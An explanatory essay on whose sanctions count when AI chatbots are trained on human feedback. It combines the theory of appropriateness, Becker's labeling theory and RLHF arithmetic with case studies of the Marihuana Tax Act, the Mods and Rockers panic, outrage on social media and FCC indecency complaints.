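# Whose Sanctions Should Count When AI Systems Learn Appropriateness from Feedback

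## Sanctions, labels and how feedback trains an AI system

AI chatbots learn what is appropriate partly from people's approval and disapproval. Companies pay people to compare a model's answers, and they also collect clicks and complaints from users. They then train the model to produce more of what people liked. The people who give this feedback may differ a good deal from those who don't, and some give far more than others. So it matters whose approval and disapproval companies count in training.

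Suppose a chatbot tells the same joke to a thousand users. Ten of them dislike it and report it six times each. The other 990 enjoy it, but nearly all of them say nothing. The company now has a log of sixty complaints and hardly any praise. If it trains the next version of the model on that log, the model will probably stop telling the joke, although 99 per cent of users enjoyed it.

That might be a mistake, or it might be the right result, for instance if the joke was about people like those ten. We can't tell which from the number of complaints.

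### Sanctions and norms

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), written mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind. The paper uses "appropriateness" for whatever guides people's conduct, dress and speech by prescribing some things and ruling out others. What is appropriate depends heavily on context, so a comedy-writing assistant should not talk like a customer-service bot. The paper defines a sanction as an utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval. This includes praise as well as punishment, so the sixty reports are sanctions, as are a smile, a laugh, a bit of gossip and a prison sentence.

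Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, call a behaviour normative when a "generically conventional" pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. "Conventional" means that people repeat the pattern because of precedent. For example, they frown at littering in the park because others have frowned at it before. "Generic" means that the convention holds among strangers across a whole society. A family's insistence that everyone wash their hands on coming home is not generic, because it binds only the family.

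By this definition, the ten users have sanctioned the joke sixty times without creating a norm against it. A norm requires a large share of a population to classify the behaviour in the same way, and nobody can establish or change one alone. Leibo and colleagues cite 2018 experiments by Centola and others in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority exceeded roughly 25 per cent of the group. The ten users are 1 per cent of the thousand users, but they made nearly all the complaints in the company's log.

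Sanctions also affect people who were never their target. Suppose someone tells a friend that the prime minister has behaved disgracefully. The prime minister doesn't hear the remark, so it punishes nobody, but it still changes the friend's idea of how a prime minister ought to behave, and perhaps the friend's vote. In Leibo and colleagues' formal account, a person is sensitive to a sanction if remembering that somebody did a thing, and that somebody else disapproved, makes the person less likely to do that thing in a similar situation, even one the person has never been in before.

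A sanction is very different from a reward in reinforcement learning, the kind of machine learning in which a program adjusts its behaviour to raise a score. A reward is a number, supplied from outside, that acts on the learner that receives it. A sanction is closer to a message. Its audience has to recognise it as approval or disapproval, which itself depends on convention, and it usually concerns a role in a setting (a prime minister in office, a guest at a funeral) more than a particular person. Chatbot training converts such messages into numbers. A user may object that a joke was fine in general but cruel to someone who had just mentioned a bereavement, but a simple thumbs-down records only the disapproval.

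Leibo and colleagues tie what is normative directly to patterns of sanctioning. Another view is that sanctions are only evidence of what is appropriate. On either view, someone has to decide which sanctions to count.

### Labeling theory

Sociologists of deviance had reached a related view by the 1960s, with more attention to power. In *Outsiders* (1963), the American sociologist Howard Becker wrote that groups create deviance by making rules and applying them to particular people, whom they then treat as outsiders. He stated the core claim of labeling theory, that deviance results from how others respond to an act and is "not a quality of the act the person commits."

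Becker allowed that whether an act is deviant depends partly on whether it breaks a rule and partly on how other people respond. He argued that the response can vary a great deal even when the act and the rule stay the same. His example came from the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski's fieldwork in the Trobriand Islands. A boy of about sixteen had a relationship with a cousin, which broke the rule against partners from one's own clan. People knew and disapproved but did nothing. Then the girl's former suitor accused the boy in front of the whole community, and the next morning the boy took his own life. Malinowski found that such relationships were not rare and that opinion was lenient as long as nobody caused trouble. The rule and the boy's conduct had not changed, but one aggrieved person had accused him publicly.

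One story like this can't show how often a single accuser makes the difference. Becker's broader argument was about who can impose rules on others. Some rules concern only the group that makes them, as when Orthodox Jews expect other Orthodox Jews to keep kosher. When a group wants outsiders to comply, its success depends on political and economic power. Adults make rules for the young, for example, and the middle class makes rules that the lower class must obey. Becker did not treat all such imposition as illegitimate (he mentions the licensing of doctors). He doubted that many rules are generally agreed on, but he called that a question of fact for research to settle. Labeling theory therefore gives a reason to check whether complainants speak for everyone else, but it does not establish that they don't.

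Two further terms belong here. A moral entrepreneur is a person or body that campaigns to create a rule or to get it enforced. According to Sociologiac's *Outsiders Howard Becker* (2023), an online summary, such campaigners play a key role in Becker's account of what counts as deviant. A moral panic, a term that the sociologist Stanley Cohen developed a few years later, is a burst of public alarm about a group or practice that is out of proportion to the threat. The threat may be real; the exaggeration lies in how serious or how typical people take it to be. (Becker worked largely from marijuana users and dance musicians, Cohen from youths fighting at the English seaside.)

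Becker also cites a study of Colorado newspapers, which found that the amount of crime news had very little to do with actual changes in crime, but that people's estimates of how much crime had risen followed the news. People who sanction others based on such estimates may be sincere and still be reacting to the coverage rather than to crime itself.

### How feedback training works

Feedback training means adjusting a model so that it produces more of what people approve of. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The starting point is a language model that has learned to predict text and then to answer questions by imitating good examples. From there the standard recipe, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and other textbooks present it, runs as follows:

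1. Raters compare answers. A rater, meaning a person who labels or compares texts to produce training data, sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these choices. This is usually a second language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, a score for how well an answer would go down.
3. The developer optimises the chatbot against the reward model. The chatbot writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

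Developers use comparisons because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. But a rater may prefer one answer to the other without finding either acceptable. In the third step, the reward model stands in for the raters on prompts that no rater saw, so a few judgments about one joke can affect the scores of many similar jokes. A sanction affects bystanders in a somewhat similar way, except that the reward model has to infer from the training pairs what the raters were objecting to.

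*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives the usual objective, which is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, the chatbot may drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model but learn from the same pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

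The link between choices and scores is normally the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

The probability is one half when the scores are equal, and it rises towards 1 as A's score rises above the other. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Therefore, no particular score marks the point at which an answer becomes acceptable. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

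The formula can compare the joke (A) with a plain answer to the same prompt (B). If the company records each of the sixty reports as a win for B over A, and twenty of the users who liked the joke each supply one record that A beat B, the joke wins 20 of 80 comparisons, or 25 per cent. The best-fitting scores make the formula give 0.25, so r_B − r_A is about 1.1, since 1 / (1 + exp(1.1)) ≈ 0.25. The plain answer scores higher, and optimisation pushes the chatbot away from the joke.

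Count each person once instead. Ten people prefer the plain answer and twenty prefer the joke, so the joke wins two thirds of the comparisons. Now r_A − r_B is about 0.7 and the joke scores higher. The opinions are the same in both calculations, but the sign has flipped. (A real reward model fits thousands of prompts at once, so the effect would be less clean than this, but repeated judgments pull on it in the same direction.)

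The formula gives the same result for ten people who complain six times each as for sixty people who complain once each, because both of its scores are for answers and it has no term for who judged them. The training data in the survey by Liu and colleagues also consist of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, so the two groups leave identical records. A developer can remove duplicates or record who made each judgment, but has to decide to do this separately from the formula.

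*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) points out that the Bradley-Terry model allows for random noise in people's choices, but not for hidden context or for people who want different things. If half the raters love the joke and half find it vile, the two answers get equal scores, just as they would if every rater had chosen at random. One possible response is to train separate models for separate communities. The strength of raters' preferences also tends to get lost. Lambert describes early work in which raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced this to a choice between the two answers before training the reward model.

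### Routes into the model

Approval and disapproval can reach a model in several ways:

- Paid raters. Developers often buy comparisons from data companies, under long written instructions. Lambert puts the cost of doing this well at hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions.
- Users. Many products show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or two answers side by side. Some developers train on the results and others only use them to measure how a model is doing.
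- Owners and governments. A company chooses the data, the raters and the instructions, and it may build in its own values or those of regulators.
- Written rules. A developer can write down how the model should behave and have raters, or another AI model, judge answers against the text. "Constitutional AI" is a well-known version in which a model does the judging.

These routes overlap. Leibo and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that raters may work less like voters than like a jury, applying someone else's standard rather than their own tastes. In that case a rater's click is the owner's sanction, and hiring more varied raters would change less than one might hope. How far raters can set their own views aside is an empirical question. The answer probably depends on how much the instructions leave open.

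It is also hard to say how much any of these routes matters for a current chatbot. RLHF once made up most of a model's training after the initial training on text. It is now one part of a longer process, which also includes training on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer and nobody's approval is involved. AI models also supply some of the comparisons. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown, and as of 2026 no developer had released an open model together with all of its human preference data and an account of how it collected them. Outsiders mostly have to infer from a model's behavior whose sanctions it was trained on.

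### Four questions to ask of a case

Late in life, Becker said he would put some of this differently. In *An Introduction to the Danish and Brazilian editions of Outsiders*, Becker (2005) took up the Brazilian anthropologist Gilberto Velho's suggestion to study accusations by asking who accuses whom, of doing what, and under what circumstances other people accept the accusation.

These questions carry over to feedback on AI systems, with two adjustments. The fate of a complaint about a chatbot may depend on arithmetic, so the counting deserves a question of its own. And for Becker an accusation had succeeded once at least some others accepted it, which leaves open what most people thought. That gives four questions for any case in which sanctions shape a rule or a model:

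1. Who sanctioned? For the joke, ten users, most visibly.
2. How did the organisation in charge count the sanctions? It counted reports, so someone who complained six times had six times the weight of someone who complained once.
3. What changed as a result? The chatbot stopped telling the joke, and perhaps others like it.
4. Did the wider population agree? It did not, since 990 of the thousand enjoyed the joke.

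The fourth is usually the hardest to answer. Readers know what the silent users thought only because the case is invented. In a real log, silence could mean enjoyment, indifference or not having noticed the report button. The people who give feedback differ from those who do not, which causes an error statisticians call selection bias. Collecting more feedback of the same kind does not remove the difference. To find out what the silent users thought, the company would have to ask a random sample of the people who heard the joke, including those who had never clicked on anything.

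## How marijuana users and seaside youths came to be seen as deviant

No one surveyed a random sample of Americans about marijuana before Congress passed the Marihuana Tax Act of 1937, the first national law aimed at the drug. Howard Becker made the Act his main example of moral entrepreneurship. In his account, one government agency overcame public indifference, got the law passed and so created a new class of outsiders. Later researchers have found much wrong with this account, though part of it survives.

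### The Marihuana Tax Act

The Act taxed marijuana dealers and transfers and set up a system of registration, according to its full title in the Senate Committee on Finance's *Taxation of Marihuana* (1937), the record of a hearing that July. Registered buyers paid a dollar an ounce and everyone else paid a hundred dollars an ounce, which in practice made it a federal crime to buy marijuana for smoking.

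The agency was the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, a part of the Treasury that Harry Anslinger had run since 1930. Becker said he could not know its officials' motives and assumed only that they saw wrongdoing that belonged in their jurisdiction and moved to put it there. They urged the states to adopt a uniform drug law and gave journalists facts and figures. Becker counted articles on marijuana in an index of American magazines. He found none in the ten years before July 1935, four in the next two years and seventeen in the two years after that. Ten of the seventeen either acknowledged the Bureau's help or repeated material it had published. One of the Bureau's stories, about a young man in Florida who killed his family with an axe, appeared repeatedly.

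At the hearings, makers of hempseed oil and birdseed objected that the bill would hurt their trade, and the government changed it to suit them. Marijuana smokers sent nobody because, Becker argued, they had no power, no organisation and no respectable grounds on which to object. The American Medical Association did send a witness, William Woodward, who opposed the bill and complained that the committee had newspaper stories but no evidence from the federal offices responsible for prisons or for children. When a member later asked on the House floor whether the association supported the bill, a colleague from the committee wrongly replied that it did.

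In 1977 the sociologists John Galliher and Allynn Walker challenged the idea that the Bureau had created a national scare, finding little sign of one. Nearly every state already had a law against marijuana, the press gave the drug little space before the Act, and Congress hardly discussed the bill. In their view, the Act mostly repeated at national level a ban the states already had on paper.

Becker's own figures support them. *Howard S. Becker, Outsiders*, an online page-by-page commentary on his account, points out that the magazine index listed over 50,000 items a year in the 1930s. Twenty-one articles in four years is about one in ten thousand, and seventeen of those belong to a two-year period that had barely begun when the Act passed. The commentary also shows that Becker misread the Bureau's aims. In the early 1930s its officials repeatedly said that they did not want responsibility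 for marijuana, and they promoted the uniform state law so that Congress would not have to act. They changed their minds around 1935, but Becker had no access to the Bureau's files and did not notice the change. Musto (1972), in *The History of the Marihuana Tax Act of 1937*, explains it by arguing that the Act was largely a response to political pressure, some of it from enforcement agencies. Much of the alarm behind that pressure concerned Mexican immigrants in the south-west. If Musto is right, the Bureau was partly passing on other people's sanctions.

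The Bureau still did much of what Becker said it did. Goode writes in *The Marijuana Smokers* that Congress passed the bill at Anslinger's insistence, with Anslinger as the chief witness and very little debate, and that President Roosevelt signed it with little public notice. Goode thinks Becker's argument explains much but not all of what happened. A small number of officials did obtain a new federal offence while the people it would affect had no say, but they did not do it by rousing the country. Public indifference, which Becker thought the Bureau had to overcome, probably made its job easier.

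This quieter version makes it harder to infer a norm from the rule. If the Bureau had whipped up a scare, the law would at least have reflected what many people felt by then, whatever had made them feel it. Instead, it reflected what some officials and alarmed local groups wanted, and hardly anyone else bothered to oppose it. That doesn't mean most Americans disagreed with it. When Gallup first asked about legalising marijuana, in 1969, only 12 per cent were in favour, so a norm against it clearly existed by then. It is hard to say how much the Act contributed to that norm. According to the commentary on Becker, marijuana smokers may already have been outcasts before 1937 wherever people had direct experience of them.

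### Clacton, Easter 1964

Britain had a much louder public alarm in the 1960s. Cohen (1972), in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, followed the reaction to the Mods and Rockers, youth styles that people came to associate with scooters and motorbikes respectively. The trouble started at Clacton, a small resort on the east coast, on the coldest Easter Sunday for eighty years. Shopkeepers had few customers, and bored teenagers heard rumours that cafés were refusing to serve some of them. Groups scuffled, threw stones, broke windows and wrecked some beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol in the air. Cohen did not want to exaggerate the events, but he still calls the two days unpleasant, oppressive and sometimes frightening.

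Almost every national newspaper led with the story on the Monday. The *Daily Telegraph* headline was "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups" and the *Daily Mirror* headline was "Wild Ones Invade Seaside – 97 Arrests". The number of arrests was correct, but only 24 of the 97 people arrested faced charges, and only about a tenth of the offenders faced a charge involving violence. Others had stolen half a pint of petrol or fraudulently obtained sevenpence of credit for an ice-cream. The local authority put the damage at Clacton at £513, a little under a year's pay for a young offender earning £11 a week, the average take-home pay in a sample at Margate, another resort. Damage at the first four resorts totalled £1,263, and the police made 293 arrests there.

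These figures may undercount vandalism, since much of it never reaches a court, as Cohen acknowledges. Of the 24 Clacton offenders, 23 had previous convictions. But the newspapers exaggerated well beyond what undercounting could explain. If one boat overturned, they reported that "boats" had. They wrote of deserted beaches at Brighton on a day when the weather had kept people away. Two headlines about dead Mods referred to accidents unrelated to the disturbances. Within days, the assistant editor of the *Mirror* conceded that the affair had been "a little over-reported".

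Local landlords, hotel keepers and officials helped journalists by giving estimates of lost trade, and the lower final figures came too late to be news. One Brighton paper blamed the Mods and Rockers for a fall of 8,000 in deckchair hire, although the temperature had dropped by 14 degrees Fahrenheit that day and the miniature railway had gained 2,000 passengers. Councillors and police spokesmen described their precautions for "next time". At Margate the chairman of the magistrates, George Simpson, called the young men in front of him "sawdust Caesars", and papers all over the country printed the phrase. One boy there told the court that he would pay his £75 fine, about seven weeks' wages, by cheque, though he had no bank account and had never signed a cheque. Four years later, at a magistrates' conference, someone told Cohen the story as proof that fines had no effect on these affluent hordes.

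Holidaymakers as a whole probably did not share the alarm. Some stayed away because of the reports, but Cohen saw parents near the beaches lifting children onto their shoulders for a better view, and people walking down from Brighton station asked him where the Mods and Rockers were that day. In August 1964, 6,000 more visitors arrived at Hastings by train than the year before, despite a publicity scare. This evidence is not a survey of opinion, but it does show that the front pages alone were a poor guide to what the public thought.

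The alarm also followed earlier scares. UnHerd (2024) points to those of the 1950s over Teddy Boys and, before them, Cosh Boys, and argues that an incident presented as shockingly new shocks people because it fits a story they already know. Cohen calls such types folk devils, visible reminders of what people should not be.

### How reaction can increase deviance

Cohen borrowed a model of this from the criminologist Leslie Wilkins, usually called deviancy amplification. It runs in a loop:

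1. A group does something mildly deviant, or merely unusual, such as dressing oddly.
2. Others notice and respond punitively.
3. The response isolates the group from conventional society. Its members come to see themselves as more deviant and seek out people in the same position.
4. They then behave in more deviant ways, which brings further punishment.

The model doesn't make this inevitable, since people may ignore a label or only pretend to accept it. But what happened at the seaside fits the model in several ways. At Clacton the main rivalry was the old one between Londoners and youths from the surrounding counties, and many of the young people there were neither Mods nor Rockers. The division between Mods and Rockers hardened later, partly because of the publicity. Newspapers also publicised the next gatherings by printing interviews in which youths named the resorts they would visit.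 Cohen thought most of those who came were more interested in seeing trouble than in making it. The typical offence was obstructing the police or using threatening behaviour. Obstruction can only happen where police are present, so heavier policing would have raised the number of offences even if the crowds had behaved as before.

These observations don't prove that coverage caused more trouble. A good test would compare resorts or weekends that differed in little besides coverage, and bank holidays offer few such comparisons. In an introduction to the 2002 edition, Cohen called the link between moral panics and folk devils the weakest in the book. He separated two claims. The first, which is fairly safe, is that a panic "causes" more deviance in the sense that people apply the label to more acts and more people. The second is that a panic also makes young people behave worse. This is a question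 of psychology, and Cohen had come to think the old talk of contagion and triggering was inadequate to answer it.

The difference matters for any system that learns from complaints, because complaints about a behaviour can rise because it has become more common, because people have become quicker to complain about it, or both. It is impossible to tell which from the total alone.

### Deciding when alarm is a moral panic

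In 1994, Erich Goode, who also assessed Becker's account, and Nachman Ben-Yehuda set out five criteria for a moral panic. People show heightened *concern* about a group or practice and feel *hostility* towards those they hold responsible. A society, or a sizeable part of it, shares a *consensus* that the threat is real and serious. The reaction is *disproportionate* to the harm, and it is *volatile*, flaring up suddenly and dying down again.

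The Mods and Rockers fit these criteria reasonably well, though it is hard to know how far the consensus extended beyond the press, the courts and the resorts. The Marihuana Tax Act did not come out of a national moral panic by these criteria, because widespread concern was missing. It better fits what Cohen's 2002 introduction calls a "quiet" construction of a social problem. "Noisy" constructions are often attached to one sensational case. In quiet ones, professionals or bureaucrats make the claims without mass publicity, so a group can become deviant in law without a panic.

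Disproportion has been the most disputed criterion for a moral panic. In 1986 the British sociologist P. A. J. Waddington objected that writers on moral panics had never said what a proportionate reaction would look like. He was criticizing *Policing the Crisis*, a 1978 book by Stuart Hall and colleagues about the alarm over mugging in Britain. Waddington argued that without such a standard, calling something a moral panic is a polemical way of saying that other people worry about the wrong things. He doubted that the same writers would use the term for concern about rape or racial attacks.

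Cohen accepted part of this. He agreed that left-wing and liberal writers had mostly applied the term to conservative causes, and that no scale exists for comparing the gravity of a reaction with that of an act. But he denied that this makes proportion meaningless. If reliable figures show that about 200 people a year win asylum on false claims, then the statement that bogus asylum seekers are flooding the country is out of proportion, and rudimentary social science is enough to show it. This answer seems right for claims about numbers, but it helps much less in a dispute over how bad something is, where both sides may accept the same figures.

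People in a moral panic may be alarmed about a real and terrible harm. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Liverpool murdered two-year-old James Bulger. The horror at the murder was proportionate, and the panic lay in what people concluded from it. Politicians and newspapers treated a kind of killing that was extremely rare, and not becoming more common, as a sign of a sick society. The trial judge said violent videos might be part of the explanation. Newspapers then suggested that the boys might have watched a particular horror film, and Scotland's largest chain of video shops burned its copies. Police later checked the families' homes and rental records and found no sign that anyone had watched that film or anything like it. So when many people sanction something at once, it is worth checking separately whether the harm occurred, how common it is, and whether the thing they are sanctioning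 contributed to it.

Angela McRobbie and Sarah Thornton objected that by 1995 there was no longer a single press addressing a single society. Folk devils and their supporters could answer back through pressure groups, specialist magazines and their own experts, and some people in youth culture welcomed a scare as free publicity. In their view, moral panics had become a routine way to make news and sell things. Cohen agreed that the theory needed updating for more fragmented media, but he didn't accept that panics now happen daily, since events like the Bulger murder remain rare.

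Groups also differ greatly in their power to contest a label. Cohen contrasts the Bulger case with the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager whom a group of white youths stabbed at a London bus stop in the same year. A judicial inquiry found in 1999 that "institutional racism" had contributed to the failure of the police investigation. This label did not stick to the police as earlier labels had stuck to the Mods and Rockers. Two national newspapers called the finding exaggerated and unfair to the force, and the police were well placed to deny or play down awkward claims. Cohen concludes that a successful panic needs a soft target with little power. The Lawrence case is perhaps the best evidence in his book that power affects who ends up deviant, because the label largely failed even though an official inquiry had applied it.

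### Enforcing a norm without believing in it

Sanctions may misrepresent the sanctioners' own views as well as other people's. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, which reports three experiments, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) argue that people who go along with a group against their own judgment sometimes criticise dissenters to look sincere.

In the first experiment, 52 students each thought they were tasting wine with five other people, who were actually simulated by a computer. Each student tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine. Cups A and B came from the same bottle, and the experimenters had added vinegar to cup C. Four of the simulated tasters praised A and rated B far lower, on average even below C. The student rated the wines next, and then the last simulated taster gave A and B the same rating. Finally, each student graded the other tasters' skill. Half the students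 believed the whole group would see these grades, and half believed the grades were secret.

Of the 51 students whose data were kept, 27 conformed by rating B below A. In public, they graded the dissenter below the tasters who had agreed with the group, but in private they graded the dissenter higher. The other students favoured the dissenter in both settings.

A second experiment, with 76 students, replaced the wine with a passage from a hoax article that the physicist Alan Sokal had written to be unintelligible. The experimenters attributed it to a distinguished Harvard philosopher. On a scale where an A is 4, students who graded it in private gave it 1.56 on average, while those who graded it in public after four others had praised it gave it 2.73. Those who praised it were again harsher on the lone critic in public than in private. In a third experiment, 45 students guessed what someone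 who had publicly praised the passage really thought of it. The praise seemed more sincere if that person had also marked down a critic. The students then guessed 7.73 out of 10, compared with 6.31 if the person had not.

These studies were small, and the participants were students who didn't know one another. The first split only 27 conformists between the public and private conditions. The experimenters inferred private beliefs from secret grades rather than asking directly. Critics also faced no consequences for criticizing. In a pilot where the group praised the vinegar wine, participants didn't go along, so false enforcement seems to need some real uncertainty, or more pressure than a group can apply through a computer screen. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2019), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, add that audiences are often alert to enforcers who have something to hide.

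Even so, the experiments reveal an ambiguity in inferring norms from visible sanctions. Leibo and colleagues define what is normative by the pattern of sanctioning, which counts even if people sanction insincerely. An observer could correctly predict that the group would mark down anyone who liked wine B, but would be wrong to conclude that its members thought B was worse. A model trained on public criticism may therefore learn accurately what gets people criticised and still be wrong about what people approve of. Collecting judgments in private helps, provided the raters believe their judgments are private.

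### Likes, shares and outrage

On social media the audience also rewards the sanctioner. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied whether such rewards teach people to express more outrage. They trained a program on 26,000 hand-labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong together with blame or a wish to punish. They then ran it on 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users. Some of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation. Others, a less political group, had tweeted about a passenger whom staff had dragged off a plane.

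When a user's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual, the user expressed about 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day. The model adjusted for how much people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets got. The effect is small, and it was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their audience liked. People whose networks were more ideologically extreme expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics, and responded less to likes. The researchers suggest that such users could see what was normal by reading their feeds.

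Tweet histories can't establish causation, since angry people may choose to join angry networks. The researchers therefore also ran two experiments, each with 120 participants, in a simulated Twitter. Participants scrolled through twelve tweets from a new network, then chose thirty times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. They were told to get as many likes as they could. Those who had seen a mostly outraged feed usually began with an outraged tweet, and those who had seen a neutral feed tended to begin with a neutral one. In the first experiment, outrage earned more likes, and both groups chose it more often as the trials went on. In the second, the neutral group got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post those, so people can evidently learn restraint from likes too.

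Brady (2025) reports a meta-analysis of 27 studies and about 4.8 million observations from real platforms, in which each additional moral-emotional word made a message 12 per cent more likely to be shared.

A thousand outraged posts are therefore not a thousand independent judgments. Some of the people who wrote the later ones had seen the earlier ones and how many likes they got, and the platform's ranking affected who saw any of them. A company that counted such posts as evidence of a norm would partly be measuring its own design. Brady and colleagues also note that they measured expressions of outrage, not the feeling, and the two can differ. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) found that readers consistently saw more outrage in messages than the people who wrote them reported feeling. The overestimate was larger among readers who spent more time learning about politics on social media.

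## Complaint systems moved by a few people: US broadcasting and Facebook names

In February 2004 Michael Powell, the chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told senators that the agency had received more than 240,000 complaints about indecent broadcasts in 2003, up from roughly 14,000 in 2002 and fewer than 350 in each of 2000 and 2001. Powell took the figures as a sign of "a dramatic rise in public concern and outrage". He apparently did not know who had sent the complaints. Later that year the trade magazine *Mediaweek* obtained an FCC estimate that one activist group, the Parents Television Council, had filed 99.8 per cent of the 2003 total.

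If the estimate is right, everyone else in the country filed about 480 complaints, which is 0.2 per cent of 240,000. Outside the Beltway's *Activists Dominate Content Complaints*, a blog post that reproduces much of the *Mediaweek* article, agrees with another blogger that this is hardly a groundswell in a population of 300 million. It is also not much more than the total for 2000 or 2001, so nearly all of the rise would have come from the Council. (Because 99.8 is a rounded figure, the remainder could be anything from about 360 to 600.)

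### How one group filed so many complaints

The Council had 24 employees, who mainly watched prime-time television, according to TVWeek's *PTC E-Mails Generate Results* (2004). When its executives objected to a programme, they e-mailed an alert to almost a million members, who could then file a complaint automatically. By the Council's count, one alert about the NBC series *Father of the Pride* produced 11,113 complaints. Members could apparently complain this way without having seen the programme.

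The Parents Television Council disputed the FCC's data. According to *Watchdog Group Submits FCC Complaint* (Halonen, 2004), it accused the agency of counting thousands of separate complaints as one and asked Congress to investigate. Its president, Brent Bozell, said that when a million people voice their concerns together, "it's 1 million people complaining." The Council claimed more than one million members in its annual report (Parents Television Council, 2005).

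Bozell had a point about how complaints were counted. Someone who sends a form letter has still expressed disapproval, and an agency that records ten thousand such letters as one complaint loses most of that information. But not every member complains. At most about 1 per cent of members complained in response to the alert about *Father of the Pride*, and a million members would be about a third of 1 per cent of the US population.

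The FCC had also changed how it counted complaints, which raised the totals. Technology Liberation Front's *WSJ Article on FCC Indecency Complaints* (2006) summarises research on these changes by Adam Thierer, an analyst at a free-market think tank. Until July 2003, the FCC counted a group's computer-generated complaints as one. After that it counted each separately, as the Council had urged. In early 2004 it also began counting every copy when one person sent the same complaint to several of its offices. If 10,000 members had each sent the same letter to five offices, the FCC would have recorded one complaint under the original method, 10,000 after the first change and 50,000 after the second.

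Thierer called this ballot-stuffing. According to Next TV's *PTC Drives Spike In Smut Gripes*, an FCC source explained the 2003 change as a way to keep track of the agency's workload. Counting every e-mail makes sense for that purpose, since somebody has to process them all. The totals became a problem when Powell and others used them to describe public opinion.

Monthly complaint totals in 2005 closely followed the Council's campaigns. Next TV's *Broadcast Complaints Down, FCC Says* reports more than 138,000 complaints in January, when the Council was campaigning against an episode of the CBS drama *Without a Trace* that included a teenage orgy scene. The total fell to 14,480 in February, when the Council ran a similar campaign against *CSI*, and to 3,884 in March, when it ran no prominent campaign. Changes in how acceptable American television was can't explain a 35-fold drop between January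 and March. In July the FCC logged 23,547 complaints, and the Council's website claimed all but five of them.

The FCC still received 6,161 complaints in the second quarter of 2005, when the Council filed none. That is over twelve times as many as everyone else supposedly filed in all of 2003. More people may have started complaining after the 2004 Super Bowl, when the singer Janet Jackson's breast was briefly exposed on live television, or other groups may have run their own campaigns. Duplicate counting may also have inflated the number. So the 99.8 per cent figure is probably best read as an estimate for one unusual year. The equivalent estimate for 2004, 99.9 per cent, left out the more than 540,000 complaints about the Super Bowl.

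### Community standards and the average viewer

These totals should not have decided whether a programme was indecent. The FCC's test required that the material depict or describe sexual or excretory organs or activities, and that it be "patently offensive as measured by contemporary community standards for the broadcast medium". To judge offensiveness, the agency considered how explicit the material was, whether the programme dwelt on it, and whether it was there to pander, titillate or shock. The community was national, and the FCC's guidance from October 2004 describes the standard as that of an average viewer or listener, "and not the sensibilities of any individual complainant."

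The number of complaints is poor evidence about this average viewer, because it doesn't show what share of the offended people complained. Five thousand complaints could come from 5 per cent of 100,000 offended viewers or from 0.05 per cent of ten million. An e-mail alert can greatly raise that share without changing how many people the programme offended, and it also brings in complaints from people who never watched.

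A low number of complaints doesn't show that viewers were content, and no number settles whether a complaint is justified. Powell defended the campaigns in a newspaper article, quoted by the partisan blog Crooks and Liars (2004), writing that their origin "does not minimize the merits of the groups' concerns". That is correct, and it applies to a single complaint too. Under the law, whether a complaint was valid didn't depend on how many people made it. The FCC's power to regulate indecency rests on a 1978 Supreme Court case about a monologue by the comedian George Carlin, and that case began with one complaint.

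The FCC required complainants to give the date, the time, the station and enough detail for staff to judge the words in context. This favoured organised complainants such as the Council, which sent transcripts and videotapes with its complaints. Belmas's *In the dark* examined 261 complaints that the FCC denied in 2004, most of them from individuals. One came from a father near Jacksonville, Florida, who objected to swearing in cartoons that his children watched at seven in the evening. He waited 204 days for a form letter telling him that he had not supplied enough context and could refile with an excerpt, a tape or a transcript. By then he was unlikely to have a recording.

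### What the complaints changed

The Council's clearest success concerned the Golden Globe Awards of January 2003. The singer Bono used the word "fucking" to intensify an adjective while accepting a prize on live television. People associated with the Council complained, but in October 2003 the FCC's enforcement staff rejected the complaints because the word had not described anything sexual and Bono had used it only in passing. The Council then appealed to the commissioners.

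In March 2004 the FCC (2004) reversed the ruling. The commissioners held that the word has a sexual connotation in any context and that its use on a national awards show was "shocking and gratuitous". They also said the network could have bleeped it out by using a short broadcast delay. They declared that earlier decisions treating isolated expletives as acceptable were no longer good law, but they did not fine the broadcasters, because those decisions had permitted the broadcast when it aired.

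A single group's appeal thus led to a stricter rule for every broadcaster in the country. It is hard to say how much the many complaints contributed. The order mentions "numerous complaints" but doesn't use their number as evidence of community standards. It is based on the word itself and on protecting children. The Super Bowl had also taken place between the two rulings, and 2004 was an election year. In *Breasts, butts, backs....oh my!*, the reporter Krysten Crawford (2004) noted that fines rose from $440,000 in 2003 to $7.7 million in 2004, and quoted a communication professor who thought politics had played an important part.

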